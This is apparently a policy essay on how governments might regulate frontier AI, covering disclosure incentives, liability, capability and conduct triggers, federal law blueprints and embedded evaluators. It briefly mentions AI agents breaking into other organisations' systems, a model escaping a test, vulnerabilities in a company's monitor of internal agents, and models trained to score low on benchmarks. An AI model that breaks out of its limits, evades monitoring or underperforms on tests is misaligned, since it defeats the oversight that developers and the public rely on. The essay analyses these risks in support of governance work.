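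The argument for voluntary disclosure is weaker for frontier AI because the people who buy a dangerous model may not be the ones it harms. A customer who wants help with programming has little reason to pay less because the model could also help someone attack a hospital. If buyers aren't suspicious of a developer that doesn't disclose risks, it loses few sales by staying silent. A legal presumption that untested models are dangerous would also pressure developers to disclose, without relying on customers.

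Polinsky and Shavell also point out that the government should require disclosure if it can perfectly control how firms gather information, because firms then couldn't choose to stay ignorant. But officials can require only the tests they think of. American bicycle makers, for example, must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for anyone heavier. AI regulators could require developers to test whether a model helps someone make a known pathogen, and still miss a new kind of danger that the developer was more likely to notice.

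### Acting before harm or after it

In the same model, disclosure rules make no difference under strict liability, where a firm must pay for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers expect full compensation, so they don't need to know the risk, and the firm still has a reason to investigate because it will bear the cost. Strict liability would be an attractive answer to strategic ignorance if a frontier developer could always pay, but a company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it.

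Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations for choosing between liability after an accident and regulation before it: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. Cost also favours liability, because courts get involved only when something has gone wrong. The other two considerations favour regulation, because a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer, and investigators might never trace an attack to a particular model, especially one whose weights anyone can download.

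Neither liability nor regulation works perfectly alone. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), regulators misjudge the risk because they lack information, and firms take too little care because they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay, so using both is generally better. For AI, using both also affects when a regulator needs evidence of intent. Before an accident, the regulator would have to predict what a developer will do, but afterwards a court can examine what the developer knew and which precautions it took, and increase the damages if the developer avoided an obvious test.

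### Plans that nobody writes down

A rule based on intent gives companies a reason to keep their plans vague. A developer that would have promised an automated researcher by a particular date might promise only to keep improving its products. Its managers might discuss the date by phone instead of in writing.

An intent-based AI law would encourage developers to leave less written evidence of their plans. Competition law, in which written plans can decide a case, offers some evidence of this effect. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. He criticised the company for training employees to avoid certain competition-law terms in writing and for letting internal chats disappear after 24 hours by default. Enough evidence still remained for Google to lose the case.

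California's SB 53 may have a similar effect on published promises. It requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, with fines if they don't. A developer that promises to test a model for 30 days takes a legal risk that it could largely avoid by promising "appropriate" testing. Vagueness also has drawbacks, since investors and potential employees want to know what a company is trying to build.

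### Whether the June order taught developers to say less

When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, some people concluded that Anthropic should have been quieter about what its models could do. David Sacks defended the order by citing the company's own warnings about Mythos. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado worries that companies "may, ultimately, offer less of both" openness and cooperation if the government responds to openness about vulnerabilities with recalls.

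Mowshowitz thinks the government was responding to real danger from the models, and rejects the idea that it was punishing Anthropic for its warnings. The immediate cause of the order was also a report of the jailbreak from another company, Amazon. A cynical developer might therefore have learned to let fewer outsiders test its models, which could be more harmful than publishing fewer warnings.

At first, events in Britain seemed to support the prediction. In September, Anthropic reportedly left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test either company's next models.

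The companies may not have made that choice freely. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. Stan (2026) also reported, in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on October 12 that the institute would keep its early access. The institute has since published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

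Developers also kept publishing unwelcome news about themselves. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later raised its estimate of catastrophic risk. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it was delaying its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

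Anthropic also changed, more subtly, how it described the danger. Provos (2026), in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, notes that the company launched Mythos Preview as a turning point for cybersecurity, then stressed after the order that less capable models could reproduce the reported findings. Both statements can be true, because the first was about everything the model could do and the second was about one jailbreak. But a company that fears another order has a reason to emphasise statements like the second.

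The public record contains little evidence of a large fall in disclosure, but it can't rule out a smaller one, because nobody outside the companies knows which findings they decided not to publish. State laws also require some reports, so continued publication doesn't prove that developers are still willing to volunteer information. Some information disappeared because of the government, which reportedly told its testing unit, several days before the order, to stop publishing evaluations.

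Companies also benefited from secrecy long before June 2026. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that companies can use trade secrets, or the fear that people will game a system, to hide behaviour that harms the public. On this view, a company that stays silent after the order might only be continuing an older habit, and the government shouldn't avoid enforcing its rules just to keep companies sharing information. It could instead require them to disclose what it most needs to know.

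The order probably has the most effect on disclosures that no law requires, such as a company telling officials about a new jailbreak. Maldonado proposes that officials keep such reports confidential and give the company a fixed period to fix the problem before taking stronger action. This would also change the decision about whether to test. If a finding led to a $30 million repair that removed the danger, testing would cost an average of $2 million + 0.1 × $30 million = $5 million, well below the $15 million cost of not testing.

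### Racing, relocation and smaller firms

Rules can also change how fast developers compete, where they operate and who can afford to join them.

| Trigger | Likely effect on racing | Easiest way to relocate | Likely effect on smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Companies can keep racing in-house | Release the model in other countries | No duties until they have a product |
| Training compute | Companies look harder for methods that need less compute | Train where no threshold applies | Exempt until large runs become cheap |
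| Known ability | Whoever finds a danger slows down while rivals continue | Offer the model where a finding has no legal effect | Testing takes a larger share of the budget |
| Intent | Rivals have to guess at each other's plans | Move planning to a foreign subsidiary | An ambitious announcement can bring duties early |

According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Anthropic would not slow or pause alone, however, because the "least cautious" developers could catch up. A rule that applies equally to the leading companies partly addresses this concern. If they all must wait 30 days before a release, their ranking stays the same. An order against only one company makes the problem worse by giving its rivals time to catch up.

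Even an equal rule helps developers it doesn't cover. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that two Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and Z.ai, released models it considered comparable around the week of the June order. Open models were still generally months behind the American leaders, so the order may have given defenders some time, but it couldn't stop the ability from spreading. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, sees the general rise in capability as the real problem and thinks the necessary collective action isn't currently possible.

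A frontier developer would find it difficult to move abroad, because it needs its researchers, chips and an enormous supply of electricity. Moving also wouldn't avoid the EU's rules, which apply to models offered in the EU wherever they were trained. Withholding a product is easier. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Meta's main dispute in the EU was about using personal data for training, so its decision is evidence that developers will withhold models from a market, but not that the AI Act makes them do so.

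Customers can move more easily than developers. Maldonado expects foreign buyers to see American models as something Washington can switch off, and to consider Chinese open-weight models that no American authority can recall. That is plausible for a hospital that lost Fable without warning, but nobody has published figures on how many customers switched.

For smaller firms, the cost of testing matters as much as the trigger. A $2 million test is 0.1% of a $2 billion research budget but 10% of a $20 million one. Under a presumption of danger, a start-up that couldn't afford the test would face duties costing $200 million and would probably abandon the model. Provos argues that a permission system would bind law-abiding American companies while open models spread beyond its reach. Maldonado wants exemptions for academics and small developers, but a broad exemption would also cover a small laboratory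 that had distilled a model able to help make a pathogen.

Clear rules can help small firms too. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that mistakes by courts make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages companies from entering a market. A company can plan its costs if meeting a safety standard in advance reduces or eliminates the damages it would face. A start-up might find it easier to explain a $2 million test to investors than a small chance of a ruinous lawsuit. But reducing damages also gives developers less reason to look for dangers that the standard doesn't cover.

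## The arguments for each approach, and rules that combine them

Developers can work around every trigger to some degree, so lawmakers choosing between capability and conduct must consider not only which is harder to evade, but also what they can fairly demand of a company and on what evidence. Conduct here means what a developer does or fails to do, such as releasing a model or leaving its weights poorly guarded. It includes carelessness as well as actions that show intent.

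### The case for regulating capability

Supporters of capability rules argue that a frontier model could cause enormous harm, that a developer can change its intentions faster than a regulator can respond, and that officials can observe capability early enough to act. If all three claims are true, a regulator who waits for bad conduct will sometimes act too late.

Critics reply, as they do in merger law, that an imagined harm can justify almost any rule. Comparing costs puts some limit on this. On average, a duty is worth imposing if:

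p × H × r > C

Here *p* is the yearly chance that a developer's models cause a catastrophe, *H* is the damage, *r* is the share of the risk that the duty removes, and *C* is the duty's yearly cost. Suppose the damage would be $100 billion. A reporting duty that costs $1 million and removes 2% of the risk is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.05%. A halt that costs $5 billion and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if *p* is above 10%. People who disagree about whether the chance is 0.1% or 5% should therefore agree on the reports. The calculation is less helpful if the possible harm is human extinction, which has no sensible price. People who take that possibility seriously may support a halt at a much lower probability.

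The argument about changing intentions is stronger for developers that have finished training a model, because they could act on a change of mind within hours, while a company that still has to train its model would need months. Lawmakers could gain time by requiring 30 days' notice before a release, without restricting anything else the company does. Notice would not help against theft or a model that breaks out of a test, because neither involves a change of mind at the company.

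Officials' ability to observe capability in time depends partly on when models are tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The problems behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development. Even an early test may be inconclusive, since testers often can't set an upper limit on what a model can do.

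Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects an ability that is expensive today to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. Tests of the leading models are therefore useful as an early warning that gives officials time to prepare, even if they never stop a release.

### The case for regulating conduct

Those who would rather regulate conduct point out that companies have built highly capable models for several years without causing a catastrophe. But that record is too short to rule out a level of risk that almost nobody would accept. If five companies have each operated for four years, they have 20 company-years between them. Even if each company had a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in that time. Most of the record also comes from models much weaker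 than today's, and in the summer of 2026 several developers' agents broke into other organisations' systems.

Another argument is that a government needs strong grounds to restrict someone who has done nothing wrong. The general principle is hard to dispute, but governments routinely restrict blameless businesses. A restaurant, for example, has to let in health inspectors even if no customer has ever been ill. Heavier restrictions need stronger grounds, so the argument counts for much more against a ban than against an inspection.

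Broad powers over capable companies also invite favouritism, because an official who can stop any sufficiently capable model can reward a friendly company by leaving it alone. The export order of June 2026 applied to one developer and came after a report from a company that sells competing models. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

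Conduct rules leave room for favouritism too, because somebody has to decide which company to investigate and whether its precautions were reasonable. The June order itself relied partly on an end-use rule. A compute threshold has faults, but it gives officials less discretion than a word like "reckless". The worry about favouritism is therefore mainly a reason to publish criteria and let courts review decisions, whichever trigger lawmakers choose.

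### Attempt and possession

Criminal law has long dealt separately with what people are trying to do and what they have the means to do. Someone commits an attempt by intending a crime and acting towards it. The Model Penal Code, an influential template that the American Law Institute published in 1962, requires a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. Buying a rope is not enough, but waiting outside the victim's house with it may be. Buying 100,000 chips would be weak evidence of a criminal purpose, because nearly everyone who buys that many wants to run a business.

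Under the Code, people can be guilty of attempting a crime even if they could never have succeeded. A thief who reaches into an empty pocket has still attempted theft. By the same reasoning, a company that took real steps towards building an AI weapon might deserve punishment even if it had no chance of finishing. A company that only announced the idea would not have attempted anything, though it might have broken other laws, such as those against threats.

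Possession offences are closer to capability rules. In many American states, having a crowbar is a crime only if the owner means to break in with it. Federal law bars most civilians from owning a machine gun made after May 1986, whatever they want it for. In 2001, Congress chose a rule between these two for biological agents, making possession a crime if the type or quantity is not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose, such as research.

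A frontier model shouldn't be regulated like a machine gun, because most of its uses are lawful and many are valuable. The test for biological agents would excuse nearly every developer, as purpose tests tend to do with general-purpose models. The rules for laboratories are a more useful comparison. American laboratories that keep the most dangerous pathogens must register, run background checks on staff, secure the material and accept inspections. The state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt to convict someone, because a conviction condemns the person. Officials can justify an inspection with much less, since it doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing, as long as they treat comparable firms alike.

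### What a blameless firm can be asked to do

The calculation above can be extended to five increasingly burdensome demands. The costs and effects are invented, and the damage is again $100 billion.

| Demand | American precedent for firms or people who have done nothing wrong | Yearly cost | Risk removed | Worthwhile if the yearly chance of catastrophe exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Banks report cash transactions above $10,000 | $1 million | 2% | 0.05% |
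| Inspection | Federal inspectors work inside meat plants | $20 million | 10% | 0.2% |
| Security | Laboratories guard dangerous pathogens | $300 million | 20% | 1.5% |
| Delay | Merging companies usually wait 30 days after notifying a large deal | $1 billion | 25% | 4% |
| Prohibition | Civilians cannot buy newly made machine guns | $5 billion | 50% | 10% |

Information and inspection are the easiest to defend, but they still need limits. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they had to comply. The Court allows surprise inspections more readily in a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and selling firearms. It has not added AI development to that group, so Congress would be wise to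 give developers a quick way to challenge a demand.

Security duties protect the company as well as the public. A developer's good intentions are a weak objection to them, because someone who steals the model may intend harm. Delay is fairest when every leading company has to wait equally long. A prohibition is the hardest demand to justify by capability alone, so a government that wants one should have evidence about the particular model, not just its category.

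Compensation could make the heavier demands fairer. When bird flu reaches a farm, the US government pays for healthy birds that it orders the farmer to destroy. If officials halted a model whose developer had broken no rule, they could similarly cover part of the loss. Having to pay would also discourage them from acting on weak evidence. But compensation might lead a company to build a model it expected the government to stop.

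### Blueprints for a federal law

These considerations suggest a graduated rule, under which officials would watch more capable developers more closely but penalise them only for their conduct. A company with a powerful model would have to report on it and admit inspectors, but would be fined only for something it had done or failed to do, such as hiding a test result. Three proposals for an American federal law use parts of this design, but they differ on whether officials should be able to stop a model.

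OpenAI published its blueprint on June 2, 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. Under the blueprint, CAISI, the government's AI testing unit, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

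This avoids giving one official a veto over new technology, which Khan accepts is a legitimate aim. But the requirement would weaken as CAISI's workload grew. If CAISI had enough staff for 20 evaluations a year and developers submitted 30 models, ten could be released without a completed evaluation, and nothing would ensure that those were the least dangerous. Khan suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI would keep developers liable for severe harm, but as Khan points out, a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. Incident reports would also miss open-weight models, because developers can't see what happens when other people run a model on their own computers.

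Anthropic published its framework eight days later. According to Khan, it proposes tests like the Federal Aviation Administration's and would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails them. Two days later, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline. Officials used much the same power the company had proposed, but without a published test.

ARI's blueprint goes furthest in combining capability and conduct. It covers a developer that has begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It counts internal use as deployment. Government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks, would check whether each company follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. Companies would also report on how far they have automated their own research, both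 every quarter and within four business days of a major change.

Under ARI's plan, "no developer is ever penalized for a truthful disclosure alone". That removes one reason to avoid testing but leaves another, since an honest report of a dangerous ability could still lead to expensive safeguards.

In an emergency, named senior officials could halt development, internal use or release. The order would expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, the June order would have expired at 5:21 p.m. on June 15 unless officials had gone to court. Fable might still have stayed offline while a judge considered the request, but the government would have had to produce its evidence within days. The actual controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and no court tested the evidence.

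ARI's plan would halt development or deployment when the regulator and the developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, until they resolve the dispute. This provision is harder to reconcile with the idea that only bad conduct should stop a company, because an examiner with a weak objection could hold up a harmless model. OpenAI's default has the opposite fault, because a dangerous model can be released just because the examiner is slow. A better default would depend on whether the company can reverse the step. A hosted model could go ahead after a short extension, since its developer can withdraw it within hours, but a release of model weights would have to wait because it can't be undone.

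Ball would rely much less on government. Under his proposal, developers could choose to join a private body that the government authorises and oversees. The body would certify that they meet a heightened standard of care, and in return they would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Several such bodies would compete, and Ball includes safeguards against a race to the lowest standard. This approach rewards good conduct and imposes nothing on a company just for being capable. But a reckless developer may prefer to stay out. ARI also rejects any such legal protection for developers.

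### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of the evidence about what a model can do and how its developer uses it is inside the company. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company, ideally with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

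In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed on November 16 with its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms differ considerably.

| Evaluator and host | Length | Access | Limits on publication |
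|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions, and special rules cover conversations with staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish no results on internal-only models |

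*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists some of Anthropic's categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. But even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for continued access, and critics still see a possible conflict of interest and want stronger government regulation.

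OpenAI's programme drew sharper criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who say it falls far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms don't meet Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

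The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for regulation, because existing laws are weakest on internal use. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will learn only about released models.

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI particularly limit evidence of intent. According to Mowshowitz, its evaluators can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned a plan to remove a safeguard, and the evaluators could neither get confirmation nor establish it independently, they could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but companies often discuss plans long before they write them down. Apollo Research's *A Pilot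 Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). That makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company broke a promise, where the delay would mainly protect its reputation.

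None of these evaluators can penalise anyone, and the companies could stop inviting them. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and eventually a route for taking serious unresolved concerns to a government body. That route would make voluntary scrutiny part of a graduated rule. Evaluators might also check whether companies were keeping a promise to slow development, which would make such promises more believable.

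### A lawsuit against development itself

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that they filed in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

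This is formally a conduct case because it accuses the companies of acting unfairly, but the conduct is building more capable models. A ruling for the nonprofits would therefore work like a capability ban on five companies. The leaders' statements, like the warnings in Anthropic's system cards, are evidence that they knew of a danger, but not that they did anything wrong.

The case also faces practical obstacles. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court made this requirement easier for nonprofits to meet in 2023, when it held that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to respond to the practice it is challenging. Judges may still decline to decide complex questions of economic policy that they think legislators should settle. An order against these five companies would leave their competitors free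 to continue, unless someone sued them too.

### Five hypothetical developers

Five imaginary companies show where the triggers differ. The fourth has distilled a model that is very good at hacking. The fifth has announced that it will build an AI weapon and sell it to anyone, but it owns only 200 advanced chips.

| Developer | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Tested dangerous ability | Release | Harmful aim | Graduated rule |
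|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cluster, no model | Not covered until training starts | Nothing to test | Not covered | Not covered | Reports on the cluster and any large run it plans |
| Strong model used only in-house | Covered | Covered, if anyone tests it | Not covered | Not covered | Inspection and security duties, with penalties for breaking them |
| Strong model released with safeguards | Covered | Covered, if testers examine the weights | Covered | Not covered | The same duties, plus tests of the safeguards |
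| Small firm releasing open weights | Probably not covered | Covered, if anyone tests it first | Covered, but too late to undo | Not covered | A test before publication, with penalties for skipping it |
| Announced weapon, no means to build it | Not covered | Nothing to test | Not covered | Covered | Questions about its plans, with penalties for a substantial step |

The rule against harmful aims covers only the company least able to cause harm. The graduated rule covers all five, but only because it uses several triggers: hardware for the first company, tests for the next three and a public statement for the last. This rule would be more complicated to run than any single threshold, and each trigger would introduce its own errors.

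The second and third companies have equally capable models, so most of their duties should be the same. Heavy extra duties at release would encourage the third company to keep its model in-house.

Small firms are the hardest to treat fairly. Requiring tests of all open-weight models would burden thousands of academics and hobbyists to catch a few dangerous models. Regulators could start with a cheap public benchmark and require a full test only of models that scored close to the leading ones. A government laboratory could run that test for free. Some firms might still skip the benchmark or train their models to score low on it, so the law would need penalties for both.

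A regulator can estimate how seriously to take the fifth company's announcement. If its 200 chips each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would need about 40 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Renting 20,000 such chips would cut that to less than five months. Distilling another developer's model could be even quicker, so the regulator would have reason to ask cloud providers and model developers whether the company had become a customer.
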